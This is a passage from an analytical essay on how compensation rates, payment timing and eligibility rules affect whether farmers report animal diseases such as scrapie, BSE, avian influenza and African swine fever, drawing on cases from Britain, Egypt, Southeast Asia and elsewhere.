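In fiscal year 1993 the government replaced the programme with voluntary certification of scrapie-free flocks. It offered farmers a payment equivalent to the old indemnity and told them it would be the last. Confirmed cases that year were more than double the number in the year before or in any later year. Scrapie develops slowly, so infections could hardly have doubled and halved again so quickly. Many farmers must have had sheep that they already suspected, or could find once they looked. Certification may have prompted some of them to check. The payment was no larger than before, so the surge is evidence of how farmers respond to a deadline. It also shows how much choice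 they had over when to report.

### What the scrapie figures leave open

Every sheep farmer in the country faced the same terms, so Kuchler and Hamm had no comparison group. The maximum payment for a registered sheep stayed at $75 for more than two decades, during which the relative payment changed only because lamb prices did. When the government changed the payment, it sometimes also changed the culling rules within a few years. The equation explains 81 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cases, but it is based on only about 40 annual figures, and two series that drift over decades can look related by chance. Kuchler and Hamm found no leftover pattern in the errors, which makes a chance relationship less likely.

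A rise in confirmed cases can also mean more disease as well as more reporting. Muhammad and Jones (2008), in *The impact of federal indemnification on livestock biosecurity*, separated the two effects. If R is reported animals, D is diseased animals, x is spending on biosecurity and i is the payment, then

dR/di = ∂R/∂i + (∂R/∂D)(∂D/∂x)(∂x/∂i)

The first term is extra reporting of animals that were diseased anyway. The second is moral hazard, in which a higher payment leads farmers to spend less on prevention, so more animals fall ill and are reported. Because scrapie has a long incubation period, sheep infected through a farmer's carelessness this year would mostly not show it until later, so the one-year elasticity is probably due mainly to reporting. The long-run elasticity is less clearly due to reporting, because it may include those later cases.

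More reports did not eliminate scrapie either. In a simple model by Kuchler and Hamm, farmers find and replace a fixed share of susceptible sheep each year. If 1 percent of sheep are susceptible and farmers find 90 percent of them each year, the number falls to a hundredth of its starting level in just over two years. If 90 percent are susceptible and farmers find 1 percent of them, a 2 percent reduction takes 21 years. A higher payment helps by raising the share found. As a programme succeeds, the remaining cases should become harder to find, so reports should respond less to payment. In the scrapie programme the response stayed strong, which suggests either that the payment was too low to make much difference to the disease or that sheep were catching it from a source no payment could remove, such as contaminated ground.

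The study also does not directly show whether 50, 75 or 90 percent of market value is enough. It measures payment relative to the price of a lamb and finds no point at which farmers suddenly begin to report.

### Britain doubles its payment for BSE

A second test comes from BSE, a closely related disease. On 13 February 1990 the British government announced it would raise compensation for infected cattle from 50 to 100 percent of market value. If underpayment had been causing farmers to hide many cases, reports should have risen sharply.

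Three weeks later, according to Hansard (1990), an opposition MP told the House of Commons that they had, and accused the agriculture minister, John Gummer, of having let infected cows into the food chain by waiting. Gummer replied that reports had been rising before the announcement and would keep rising, because cattle that had eaten contaminated feed years earlier were only now falling ill. Another MP pointed out that farmers were notifying more than 460 cows a week, above the peak of 350 to 400 that the government's scientific advisers had forecast. Reports would have risen after February under either account, and three weeks is too short to separate a jump from an upward trend. Exceeding the forecast doesn't show which account is right either, since the advisers could have underestimated the epidemic.

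Witnesses at the later public inquiry into the government's handling of BSE disagreed about how much money mattered. Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* reported that Sir Richard Southwood, who had led the scientific advisers, said his group had wanted full compensation from the start to discourage farmers from sending infected cattle for food. But according to Farmers Weekly's *Farmers under-report BSE cases*, another witness, Stephen Dealler, a doctor who studied BSE, had surveyed farmers at the Great Yorkshire Show in 1994, when compensation was already full market value up to a ceiling. He found that nobody wanted a case at any price, partly because it reduced the value of the rest of the herd. Many rushed cattle to the abattoir at the first signs of disease.

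A survey at an agricultural show is weak evidence, but Dealler also told of a farmer from Skipton who bought cattle in the early stages of BSE from other farmers at low prices, waited for the symptoms to develop and then collected compensation. The sellers could have waited and collected it themselves, but they took less money, presumably to keep BSE off their farms' records. This suggests that full payment for the animal would not have covered their losses from a confirmed case.

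In a written answer in Hansard (1996), the government estimated that paying 100 percent before February 1990 would have cost it only about £3.5 million more. That would have been worth paying even if the extra reports had kept only a modest number of infected cattle out of food.

### Bird flu and the recommended range

With scrapie and BSE, owners have months to look for sick animals, compare offers and wait for better terms, but poultry farmers facing avian influenza have only days. A higher payment can do little to make them search harder, because the dead birds are obvious, and they have to decide before they have time to learn about a new rate. They can still choose between the state's money and a dealer's, but only briefly and mainly for birds that still look well. Higher payment therefore probably also encourages reporting in fast epidemics, but there is no reason to expect an elasticity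 near 1.75.

The field evidence on bird flu is mixed. The World Bank team's clearest case of failure is the country that paid 15 percent. In Indonesia, however, the level of culling was reportedly reasonable, especially where officials enforced movement restrictions well, even though payments were apparently always well below the market price of $2 a bird. Payments began at around $1 and varied between regions. The agriculture department recommended 50 percent of market value, but some farmers were promised less.

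Low payment can work in those conditions, because a farmer who can't move birds can't sell them for much. The price used to set the payment may matter too. If Indonesian prices had fallen during the outbreak as far as Cambodia's did, half of the earlier price would have been more than a bird's market price. But "reasonable culling" means that owners gave up birds once a team had arrived, not that they had called the team, so Indonesia is better evidence about compliance than about early reporting.

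Thailand paid 100 percent of market value in the first wave of 2004, from January to May, and 75 percent in the second, from July to December. Comparing the two waves is a poor test of how the rate affects reporting, because by the second wave farmers and officials had months of experience with the disease and the payments.

The team based its recommendations on cases like these. It advised governments to pay at least 50 percent and at most 100 percent of the farm-gate value of a healthy animal before the outbreak. Within its preferred range, it advised 75 percent where governments control animal movements poorly or have had several outbreaks, and 90 percent where they control movements firmly. A government facing its first outbreak could pay up to 100 percent, because a quick response might stop the disease from becoming established.

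The advice on movement control protects the state against people who bring in birds from elsewhere to be culled. But poor control also makes it easier for owners inside the infected area to sell, so meeting the reporting condition requires a higher rate in the places where the team advised a lower one. No single rate solves both problems for a government that can't police its roads. Checking how long birds have been on a farm before paying for them would help more than changing the rate.

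The team was also inconsistent about its evidence. In the chapter on rates, it admitted that little work linked higher payment to more reporting, but in the final chapter it wrote that the literature and field visits "clearly show" that rates below 50 percent fail to secure enough compliance and that 75 to 100 percent secures a high level. The earlier statement fits the evidence better. The 15 percent case is good reason to avoid very low rates, but Indonesia doesn't fit a firm threshold at 50 percent, and the case studies provide no basis for distinguishing 75 percent from 90.

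### Evidence after 2006

The gap remained nine years later, when Barnes, Moxey and colleagues (2015) published *The effect of animal health compensation on 'positive' behaviours towards exotic disease*, a rapid review commissioned by the British government on how compensation affects reporting and biosecurity. They read 107 papers and found little overlap between economic and behavioural research. Economists mostly built models that assumed farmers respond to payment, and seldom checked them against what farmers did. Behavioural researchers asked farmers about trust, guilt, shame and knowledge, but seldom about payment.

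Kuchler and Hamm's scrapie study was one of the few exceptions. Another compared 89 French oyster farmers who had reported deaths among their stock with 27 who had not. Compensation for lost production was a clear incentive to report, but some farmers had got so used to oysters dying that they no longer reported it, and others didn't know what the reporting system was for. In Nigeria, researchers studied which kinds of compensation farmers preferred using a choice experiment, in which farmers choose between hypothetical schemes. Such an experiment can vary the rate while holding other conditions constant, but farmers make their choices without facing sick birds or a dealer ready to buy them.

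The review also covers research on the Dutch rule, under which farmers receive half the value of sick animals and nothing for dead ones. Of 76 pig farmers surveyed, 56 percent agreed that the difference between the payments for sick and dead animals was a good incentive to report. That is not a large majority for a rule designed to encourage reporting.

Barnes and colleagues concluded that few studies established a causal link between compensation and reporting. They nevertheless suggested that partial payment may improve biosecurity, provided governments attach conditions that encourage reporting. This suggestion comes almost entirely from the models, and they acknowledged as a weakness that even full payment for the animals does not cover lost contracts or the distress of losing a herd that the family has bred for generations.

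Many studies of pig farmers have since been done on African swine fever, but most examine farmers' reasons and attitudes instead of comparing reporting at different compensation rates. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Farmer and Consumer Responses to African Swine Fever Outbreaks*, surveyed 920 farmers in 108 villages in the Chinese provinces of Henan, Hubei and Hunan, and asked about government compensation. Their main analysis, though, concerns public feeling on social media. They found that negative feeling was associated with a stronger sense of risk among farmers, and suggested that this could lead some to delay reports or sell pigs early. If they are right, the same payment may do less to encourage reporting during a panic.

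Several of these studies describe farmers' concern about losing healthy animals in a cull. In *What Determines Pig Farmers' Epidemic Coping Behaviors*, an interview study in China, one farmer accepted the culling of infected pigs but wanted the others tested first. *Understanding the knowledge, attitudes, and practices of stakeholders* suggests that fear of losing healthy pigs was a reason for not reporting in the Philippine municipality of Abuyog, and that the size and timing of compensation may also have mattered. *A stochastic simulation model of African swine fever transmission* lists low compensation rates in Vietnam's Red River Delta alongside farmers' fear of losing all their pigs if one is infected.

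These two complaints overlap. Suppose a farmer has 20 pigs worth $100 each and one falls ill. If the state culls them all and pays 80 percent of their value, the farmer loses $400, nearly all of it on animals that still look healthy. A farmer who thinks the sick pig probably has some other disease can bury it and lose $100.

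## Late and uncertain payment

Before reporting disease, a farmer needs to know more than the compensation rate. The money may arrive weeks or months after the cull, and the farmer may doubt that the government will ever pay. Animals may also die between the report and the cull, and many schemes pay nothing for them, even if the government settles every valid claim the same day. These three problems have different causes, although people often call them all slow payment. In the reporting condition, a wait lowers d, doubt lowers p, and deaths before the cull reduce the part of V that the government pays for.

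### One day or six weeks

The World Bank team, citing evidence from two countries, called prompt payment the most important factor in getting owners to hand over a high share of their birds. In an unnamed Southeast Asian country, the share of birds culled reportedly rose significantly when owners were paid within 24 hours instead of the usual six weeks or more. In Indonesia, the team wrote, timing mattered more than price to small commercial and backyard producers.

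Neither case is well documented. For the unnamed country, the team gave no culling figures and did not say what else had changed. Other conditions may well have changed, since the team also found that owners in Southeast Asia presented more birds when a person nearby had caught the disease. The outcome was the share of birds culled, not the number of owners who called a vet. The Indonesian finding is a single sentence that cites no survey or other source, and its wording is so unclear that it may mean only that timing mattered more to small producers than to large ones.

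A large effect would also be hard to explain by the wait alone. At 15 percent annual interest, a six-week delay reduces the value of a payment by less than 2 percent. For a smallholder who borrows from a moneylender at 10 percent a month, the reduction is about 12 percent. An owner who would give up birds for cash tomorrow but not for cash in six weeks may have no other income in the meantime, or may not believe the money is coming. The team gives both reasons, explaining that prompt payment replaces a lost livelihood and that smallholders who see their neighbours paid expect to be paid themselves.

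Large firms can wait for compensation because they are more certain to receive it and can borrow in the meantime. The team said timing was not an issue in most developed countries and gave the example of the European Union, which it said allowed up to four years for payment. It cited no regulation for this, and a legal maximum does not show how long farmers waited. At 5 percent interest, a four-year wait would cost a farm about 18 percent of the value of its compensation. A family that buys food with its egg money could not survive such a wait, though a solvent company with a certain claim could.

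### Why governments pay late

Governments often have no money ready when an outbreak starts. The team suggested that they be able to pay, at short notice, 75 percent of the average farm-gate price for a set share of the national flock. It put this share at 10 percent for major poultry exporters that want to avoid vaccination, 5 percent for countries with few exports and many smallholders, and 1 percent for countries with strong biosecurity, sound public finances and little concern about trade. A country with many smallholders and 200 million birds worth $2 each would therefore need $15 million. Governments are reluctant to set aside that much money for an outbreak that may never happen.

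Local governments could pay first and reclaim the money later, but the team found that districts were reluctant because they might have trouble getting it back. Local officials, like farmers, may therefore doubt that the central government will pay.

Checking each claim for fraud before paying it also makes owners wait. If officials pay first and audit later, the carcasses are gone, and an auditor can't easily tell whether the farmer and the cullers agreed to inflate the count. In Indonesia, vets paid owners in cash at the cull and then claimed the money back on a form signed by the vets, the village head and every owner. This reportedly worked well and may help explain why Indonesian owners gave up birds for low payments, although the team did not say whether vets were already paying this way in 2004.

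Vouchers reduce the risk of robbery, but a study in Niger suggested that villagers might not understand or accept them, or might struggle to cash them because of distance, bureaucracy or corruption. A family that doubts it can cash a voucher still has a reason to sell its birds.

The team advised paying small farmers within 24 hours, but the World Bank's own projects fell well short of this. Among the 13 projects the team reviewed, the shortest planned interval before payment was 7 to 15 days and the longest was 60 days. Seven had set no interval when the Bank approved them.

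### Whether farmers believe the promise

A promise of compensation can encourage farmers to report disease only if they have heard about it. In several countries in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, communities and districts often lacked basic information about rates and procedures. Some governments were reluctant to announce terms before a cull, perhaps because they feared that owners would move birds to collect the money or that the budget would not cover the promised payments. In one West African country, announcing exact sums far in advance apparently led to fraud, and the advice there was to wait until two days before the cull.

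The World Bank team recommended publishing the procedures and percentage rates before any outbreak and the exact sums 48 hours before culling. Owners decide whether to report before anyone has ordered a cull, so the exact sums come too late to influence the first report. The procedures and rates give owners something to rely on when they first see a sick bird, provided they trust what was published.

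In Vietnam, the central government initially offered 5,000 dong ($0.32) per culled bird and encouraged provinces to add to it, but a quarter of the poorest provinces had no money to do so. The compensation a farmer could expect therefore depended on the province's finances.

Surveys show dissatisfaction with compensation more clearly than they show its effect on reporting. In *A knowledge, attitude and practices assessment of control measures for bovine tuberculosis*, Kgasi and Michel (2025) surveyed 61 small-scale cattle farmers and 15 veterinary officials in northern KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, about tuberculosis and brucellosis, an infection that makes cows abort. Eleven of the officials disagreed that compensation for cattle culled for brucellosis was adequate, and 12 disagreed for tuberculosis. Kgasi and Michel did not ask farmers this question. About 95 percent of the farmers agreed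 that owners should report every abortion, but this opinion does not show how many abortions they reported.

*Knowledge, attitudes and practices related to avian influenza among poultry workers* (Neupane, Khanal and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 96 farm owners and employees in Nepal's Rupandehi district in April 2009, a few months after the country's first outbreaks. All of them agreed that the authorities should cull every bird on affected farms or in affected areas, but only 42 percent thought the compensation plans were adequate. When asked what they usually did, 1 percent said they notified the district livestock office about sick birds, and 4 percent said they did so about dead ones. Nearly all said they treated sick birds and buried dead ones.

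Neupane and colleagues did not test whether poor compensation kept these people from reporting. About 40 of the 96 thought compensation was adequate and only about four reported dead birds, so at least 36 or so people did not usually report even though they thought compensation was adequate. Rupandehi had not yet had a case of H5N1, and poultry often die of other causes, so the answers describe how people treated everyday deaths. People might act differently if half a flock died overnight, although someone who has never called the livestock office is unlikely to call it on the first day of an outbreak.

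### Healthy, sick and dead animals

Many schemes, like the Dutch one, pay the full rate for healthy animals, less for sick ones and little or nothing for dead ones, so an owner who waits loses money. Paying nothing for dead animals also discourages people from bringing in carcasses from elsewhere, and officials don't need to work out what killed each bird. That can be difficult, because other diseases, such as Newcastle disease, kill up to 30 percent of small commercial and backyard poultry in many developing countries. One North African country instead paid 60 percent more for birds that had died than for suspect birds culled in neighbouring areas, which rewarded owners for waiting.

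A sliding scale rewards early reports only if officials respond quickly. A team may take more than three days to reach a remote village, and by then any chickens that had avian influenza when the owner reported it will be dead. An owner who reports at once may receive no more than one who waited. Delays in valuation can cause the same problem. In Scotland, officials had to arrange a valuation and agree a value for each animal before removing infected cattle, and owners received nothing for those that died in the meantime.

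Paying nothing for dead birds also undervalues them, because people in many villages sell dead and dying poultry. The World Bank team therefore recommended that most developing countries pay something for dead birds, though much less than for sick or healthy ones. It thought it better to pay for some birds that had died of other causes than to leave infected carcasses in trade.

Nigeria had a more precise rule, under which an owner whose birds had died could still claim compensation by proving that a local authority had received the report while the birds were alive. The owner also needed a signed record of the stamping out, or a certificate from the village's traditional ruler or civil authority. Owners would therefore lose money if they reported late, but not if officials arrived late. The rule's weakness is that a village head might certify a neighbour's birds without having seen them.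 The team reported no results from the rule.

### Britain's change of October 2022

Britain pays compensation only for healthy birds. Until October 2022, it paid only for those still healthy when the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) killed them. Defra, the environment and farming ministry, told Parliament that APHA counted the healthy birds near the start of a cull and then subtracted any that died before the end.

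This rule became costly for farmers when a strain of H5N1 that killed birds quickly arrived and APHA fell behind with its culls. By late November 2022, the country had recorded more than 130 cases in two months, and APHA had a 30 percent vacancy rate, which its chief executive blamed on a shortage of vets. In the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), the turkey producer Paul Kelly told MPs about an outbreak in a flock of about 9,000. Twenty birds died on a Thursday evening, and Kelly's firm reported it the next morning. A vet took samples that day, but the results did not come back until Monday morning, and by lunchtime every turkey was dead. Kelly said the business had lost £1.2 million that year from turkey deaths. One MP said the money was going to "the lucky farmer" whose inspection came early.

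The government announced new terms in late October and applied them from the first of that month. According to its guidance, *Compensation for animals culled to control animal diseases*, APHA now assesses the birds' health at the start of the planned cull or 48 hours after the decision to cull, whichever is sooner. Defra said it made the change because of the rapid deaths and the delays to culling. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022), a minister added that there had been "too much uncertainty" about what farmers were entitled to, and that settling their entitlement earlier should also speed up payment.

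A hypothetical flock shows how much the date of the count matters. It has 1,600 healthy birds when the farmer first notices the disease, and that number halves every day. Officials decide to cull one day after the report, but the team arrives four days after that.

| When officials count the healthy birds | Birds paid for if the farmer reports at once | Birds paid for if the farmer waits a day |
|---|---|---|
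| At the report | 1,600 | 800 |
| At the decision to cull | 800 | 400 |
| 48 hours after the decision (rule since October 2022) | 200 | 100 |
| At the cull (earlier rule) | 50 | 25 |

Under the new rule, this farmer is paid for four times as many birds as under the old one, but still for only an eighth of the 1,600 that were healthy at the time of the report. A dealer who offered more than an eighth of full value for all 1,600 would be offering more than the state. Reporting a day sooner would get the farmer paid for 100 more birds, compared with 800 more if officials counted the healthy birds at the time of the report. The rule would have made almost no difference to the payment for Kelly's turkeys if officials had decided to cull only when the results arrived on Monday.

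The MPs asked the government to pay for all birds that were alive when the farmer reported the disease. Defra (2023) refused, saying that compensation is not intended for animals that will die of the disease anyway. This is sound as an argument about restitution, because the state has destroyed nothing if the virus killed the bird first. But in the same letter Defra said that the purpose of compensation is to encourage prompt reporting, and on that basis the MPs had the better case. Counting the birds at notification would be difficult in practice, since officials would have to rely on the farmer's figures or arrive the same day.

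Poultry farmers also challenged both rules in court. According to Brick Court Chambers' *High Court finds DEFRA unlawfully failing to compensate farmers for preventive culls* (2024), APHA had often been late to cull condemned flocks, and significant numbers of healthy birds had caught the disease before the cull. Smallholder's *Poultry farmers win High Court fight* reported that one producer put its loss at a single site at nearly 500,000 birds and £1.5 million, a figure Defra disputed. In January 2024 the High Court found both rules unlawful. The judge called the 2022 change "relatively minor" and said it did little to reduce the effects of delay. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in December 2024 and accepted the government's reading of the law, according to FTB Chambers' *Court of Appeal Upholds Government's Interpretation of Poultry Culling Compensation Legislation* (2024).

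The government has said more about the aims of the change than about its results. In March 2023 Defra wrote that payments were already faster. In *Avian Influenza*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Zeichner (2025) again said that the change led to faster payments. Neither gave figures or said whether farmers had begun to report sooner. Earlier reporting would be hard to detect, because the number of outbreaks was changing quickly and some producers, if Kelly's account is typical, were already reporting within a day.

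## Smallholders, contract growers and traders left out of payment

People who can't claim compensation don't benefit from a good rate or prompt payment. Their chance of being paid, p in the reporting condition, is zero. In their position, the owner of the invented farm would lose 20,000 by reporting and still gain 84,400 on average by hiding the disease.

Some people can't claim compensation because the rules exclude them, while others qualify but still go unpaid. A government can make excluded owners eligible by changing a rule, but it needs staff, records and cash to pay those who already qualify.

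### Exclusion by rule and in practice

Compensation rules can exclude large farms as well as small ones. The World Bank team found that Indonesia paid nothing to its industrial and large commercial poultry farms, while another Southeast Asian country limited compensation to farms of up to 5,000 birds. Excluding large farms is probably less dangerous, because a large farm can't get rid of tens of thousands of birds as quickly as a household can sell or eat a few.

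A ban on keeping birds also excludes their owners from compensation, because they can't claim for an illegal flock without admitting to it. Several countries have banned small urban flocks because of the risk to human health. Researchers observed that such bans often lead people to keep backyard flocks in secret, and their fieldwork in Egypt suggested that more than one in ten poultry producers there kept a small urban flock.

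In 2006 Nigeria's government set compensation at 250 naira ($1.90) for every culled bird, whatever its type or age. In practice, the money reportedly went to large commercial farms and not to small-scale owners. The World Bank team's entry for Nigeria also records no payment for birds that died of H5N1, which casts doubt on whether the government applied its rule allowing claims for birds that died after a report.

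Few governments have a list of backyard flocks, and making one during an outbreak can spread the disease. This reportedly happened in at least two low-income countries, where agents went from village to village registering producers. The team therefore favoured recording each owner and flock at the cull, with veterinary, financial and civil officials present. This works for owners who still have their birds when officials arrive, but not for villagers who have already killed a small sick flock themselves. It also gives unregistered owners little assurance of payment when they are deciding whether to report.

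Payment can also go to the wrong member of the household. Backyard birds often belong to a woman, but officials may pay her husband as head of the household. She may receive none of the money, even though she feeds the birds and is likely to be the first to notice a sick one. The team listed this as a problem without estimating how common it was or whether it reduced reporting. One proposal in Vietnam was to add a women's union representative to the group supervising each cull.

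A choice experiment in Nigeria by Adewale Oparinde and Ekin Birol compared farm households' preferences for cash compensation and for programmes to support their livelihoods. A similar experiment could vary who in the household receives the money to test how much this matters.

A standard payment can also effectively leave out owners of unusually valuable birds. The World Bank team reported such difficulties with song birds in Vietnam, native kampong chickens in Indonesia and fighting cocks in Thailand.

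### Egypt stops paying smallholders

The most direct evidence that farmers stop reporting when they are excluded from payment is a short passage about an unnamed North African country. According to the World Bank team, the country first compensated all poultry farms and then only large ones. Reports from smallholders peaked early and "dried up completely" once their payments stopped, leaving the main source of the virus unchecked. Elsewhere the team described a North African government that promised to pay everyone, then only licensed farms, then only larger farms, and finally nobody.

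The country is almost certainly Egypt. The team did fieldwork there, and its entry for Egypt lists compensation of $0.87 per chicken for large commercial farms and nothing for small-scale and backyard ones.

Egypt announced its first confirmed case on 17 February 2006. According to US Embassy Cairo's *Egypt* (2006), a diplomatic cable of 9 March, government policy was to cull all birds within three kilometres of a positive sample and pay 5 Egyptian pounds ($0.87) for each. Three weeks into the outbreak, the promised money had not arrived. Many farmers were certain that others had been compensated, but said they had received nothing themselves. Some smallholders who reported early may have done so because of a promise the government had not kept.

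Sharp (2008) reported in *U.N. bird flu chief says compensation is key* that, according to Egypt's agriculture ministry, the compensation programme ended in May 2006. Albrechtsen, Riviere and Rushton wrote that Egypt had paid no compensation since September 2006. Both dates could be right if the ministry closed the programme in May and spent the summer settling old claims. Neither date shows when smallholders lost their eligibility, so it is impossible to check whether their reports came before or after that.

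The World Bank team published no reporting figures, and the figures from other sources are only suggestive. In early March 2006 the health ministry said that 70 percent of infected birds had been in household flocks. *Epidemiological Findings of Outbreaks of Disease* (Aly, Arafa and Hassan, 2008) recorded 1,024 cases from February to December, of which only 204, or 20 percent, were in backyard flocks. A collapse in smallholder reports after March could explain the difference, but the ministry counted birds while the paper counted cases, and neither separated owners' reports from infections that officials found themselves.

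Several other things changed in Egypt during those months:

- By early March the government had banned backyard, rooftop and unlicensed small flocks, so owners who reported were admitting an offence. The ban was already in force during the early weeks, however, so it does not easily explain a later fall.
- Officials had culled so heavily that Sharqia, Qalyubia and Giza had almost no poultry left by 9 March. Fewer flocks remained to report.
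- Egypt began mass vaccination, which probably reduced the number of visible outbreaks.
- From 2006 to 2008, H5N1 in Egypt was mainly a winter disease. Reports would have fallen in spring even if the payments had continued.
- The government gave up on the villages. According to WATTAgNet's *Egypt plays a dangerous game with H5N1*, a trade-press article from 2007, it had stopped monitoring the disease and culling birds in rural areas, partly because village flocks were so hard to deal with.

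Backyard owners still had a strong reason not to report the disease when it returned in October 2006. WATTAgNet's *Egypt hit hard and hits back hard* called persuading them to report, and so lose a staple source of protein, virtually impossible. It described backyard flocks as a stubborn reservoir of infection and traced all 24 human cases up to that point to village birds. The season can't explain the owners' reluctance, and the ban on private flocks apparently no longer did either. Daily News Egypt's *Government signals shift in avian flu combat policies as disease returns* reported that the government was repeating most of its earlier measures but not the ban. Officials destroyed every bird in one quarantined area near Luxor, and the newspaper could not establish whether the owners were paid.

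In 2007, tests found the virus in 246 of 816 backyard flocks but in only 35 of 3,610 commercial farms. As the World Bank team had said, the virus was clearly common in the flocks of owners who received no payment. It is harder to say whether payment would have led those owners to report infection. The end of payment probably did reduce reporting, since owners had an obvious reason to keep quiet if they would lose their family's eggs and meat without compensation. But officials also stopped visiting the villages at roughly the same time, and owners had little reason to report disease if nobody would respond.

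In 2008, according to Sharp, Egypt's agriculture minister, Amin Abaza, said that the government could not afford compensation and was offering free vaccination instead. He expected owners to report anyway, because they now understood that the disease could kill their children. Vaccinating household flocks had cost 150 million pounds by then. At the 2006 rate of 5 pounds a bird, that sum would have compensated owners for 30 million birds, about as many as Egypt culled in 2006. But the government had reason to doubt that the money would reach the right people, because Albrechtsen and colleagues found that widespread misuse had quickly used up the original fund.

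### Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam

*Role of regulatory capacity in the animal and human health systems* (McPake, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) compares responses to avian influenza in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam. All three countries culled poultry, but only Vietnam had a formal policy of compensating owners. Laos had sometimes paid from contingency funds. Cambodian law did not provide for compensation, and farmers there generally received none.

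Cambodian owners told the researchers that they avoided culls by not reporting disease, or by moving, hiding or selling their birds. They worried about their neighbours' flocks as well as their own, and some village chiefs shared the concern. Owners who had borrowed money to start a poultry business had another reason not to report, because they would still have to repay the loan after losing the birds.

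McPake and colleagues' 2019 interviews are good evidence about why people hide birds, but they can't show how much difference compensation makes. The researchers did not compare reporting rates, and only 13 of the 44 interviews were with poultry owners: five each in Cambodia and Laos and three in Vietnam. The owners in Cambodia and Vietnam were mainly smallholders near recent outbreaks, while those in Laos ran larger farms and often had no experience of an outbreak.

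The interviews also suggest that compensation alone would not have been enough in Cambodia. One owner had never heard of H5N1 and thought that every household's chickens died in large numbers in a certain season. Village animal health workers would normally receive reports, but owners found them hard to reach or short of supplies, and associated them with culling. Officials in all three countries said that public money for a response became available only after the government had declared an outbreak. Until then, local staff relied on donors or their own money for petrol and supplies. A Cambodian owner who reported early could therefore lose the flock without payment, or get no response.

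### Contract growers

In contract farming, a company usually owns the birds and a grower raises them. The company, often called an integrator, supplies the capital, and the grower supplies the labour, land and buildings. The grower sees the flock every day but has no claim to compensation if the state pays only owners.

The World Bank team recommended paying whoever makes the management and sales decisions, usually the owner. In contract farming, the grower manages the flock day to day, but the company decides when to sell it. The team described the usual American practice as paying the company and encouraging it to share the money with its growers. It warned that growers in developing countries might never receive any of it, and suggested splitting the payment, with the grower's share based on days worked. Its appendix describes American terms under which the company receives half of market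 value and the grower receives what the flock would have earned.

In the table's example, a grower has 20,000 broilers worth $1.50 each. The company pays the grower $100 a day over a 42-day cycle, and officials cull the flock after 28 days. The table assumes a compensation rate of 75 percent except under the American terms.

| Terms | Company receives | Grower receives |
|---|---|---|
| Owner only | $22,500 | Nothing, unless the company shares |
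| Split by days worked | $19,700 | $2,800 |
| American terms in the appendix | $15,000 | $4,200 |

Splitting the payment between the company and the grower costs the government nothing extra, because the grower's share comes out of the company's. It also gives the company less reason to report disease. That matters less if the company would have reported anyway, for example to protect its export trade, but a company can also send a suspect flock to slaughter early instead of reporting it.

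A grower who hides avian influenza is unlikely to save their fee, because infected chickens die within days. The main reason to hide it is that, after a report, the building stands empty and the grower may lose the contract. If the building stands empty for 12 weeks, the grower in the example loses another $8,400, which none of these terms covers. The company may lose less, since it can place its next chicks with another grower.

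In Brazil and Thailand, vets employed by the companies monitor many contract flocks, so a grower hiding disease would often need the company to stay silent too. Where company vets rarely visit, a scheme that pays only the company depends on reports from growers it doesn't pay. The World Bank team called this a potential loophole in disease control and said many countries were only beginning to address it.

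If the grower owns the birds instead, the grower receives the compensation but has to reimburse the company for what it put in. A grower who expects most of the payment to go to the company has little more reason to report than one who is paid nothing.

### Traders

Traders may know about an outbreak before officials do, because they visit many farms and owners of sick animals come to them. They can buy suspect birds cheaply, mix them with healthy ones and sell them in another district the same day. Pig traders in China after 2018 and sheep dealers in Britain in 2001 also moved infected animals between farms and markets.

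When a government declares an outbreak, traders can lose their whole business. According to the US Embassy in Cairo, live birds sold through small retailers made up 90 percent of Egypt's poultry trade before 2006. The government then closed every poultry shop and banned the transport of live birds between districts. About 600 poultry workers demonstrated in central Cairo on 1 March, and others followed in Alexandria, demanding better compensation and the reopening of their businesses. The trade survived, and tests in 2009 found H5N1 in 108 of 944 live-bird markets. The tests do not show whether the traders knew their birds were infected.

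The World Bank team found only one case in which a government had paid people in the market chain other than poultry owners. In May 2001, Hong Kong's government culled the poultry in its markets, suspended the trade, and provided compensation and financial help for everyone employed in the live markets. The team thought this could work only where the traders were few and easy to find and the cost to the government was small. It added that some form of compensation might be worth studying wherever markets were clearly spreading disease.

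Ordinary compensation would do little for a trader. Suppose a stallholder buys 100 broilers each morning for $1.20 each and sells them for $1.50, making $30 a day. If the stallholder reports sick birds and officials close the market for three weeks, the stallholder loses that day's birds, worth $150 at sale price, and $600 in profit over the remaining 20 days. Compensation at 75 percent of the birds' sale price would be $112.50, or 15 percent of the total loss. To make reporting worthwhile, the state would have to pay for lost trade, as Hong Kong did.

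Such losses are hard to verify because a trader's stock changes daily, and in developing countries traders mostly rely on verbal agreements, often with relatives or people of the same ethnic group. Officials could avoid counting birds by paying each registered stallholder a fixed sum for every day of closure. But this would miss the travelling buyers who collect birds at the farm gate, who are best placed to carry disease between farms.

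Fraud is a risk even when the state pays only farmers. Egypt's agriculture ministry said that some farmers had paid up to $175 for an infected bird to infect their flocks and claim compensation. At that price, with compensation of $0.87 a bird, this would be profitable only for a farmer with more than 200 birds that had become almost impossible to sell. The US Embassy also heard anecdotal reports of producers bribing officials to declare their areas infected. If the state compensated traders too, they could profit by buying birds that were already sick. A trader who bought a sick broiler for $0.40 and received $1.13 in compensation would make $0.73.

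Many people would also object to paying traders who have spread the disease. The World Bank team wanted schemes to exclude anyone who had knowingly spread it, but it is hard to prove that someone knew. A very low purchase price would be some evidence that the buyer suspected disease, if anyone had recorded the price.

Paying traders for birds could reduce reporting by farmers. Traders who expected $1.13 from the state for any broiler would compete for sick ones and bid up their price. That would raise the farmer's salvage value, S in the reporting condition, and make selling without reporting more attractive. A fixed payment for each day of closure would not have this effect, because it would not depend on how many birds a trader held. But it would give no trader a particular reason to report first, since everyone in the market would receive it regardless of who reported. Hong Kong's package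 is not evidence of whether compensation would lead traders to report, because the government had already ordered the cull and the closure.

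## Who pays: African swine fever in China after 2018

Unlike Egypt's smallholders, Chinese pig farmers kept their right to compensation throughout the African swine fever epidemic that began in 2018. But they could claim it only after an official diagnosis, and the local governments that had to arrange the diagnosis also had to pay part of the compensation. This gave local officials a reason not to confirm the disease. A farmer's chance of being paid, p in the reporting condition, therefore depended on whether those officials were willing to send samples to a laboratory.

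### The bill for 1,000 pigs

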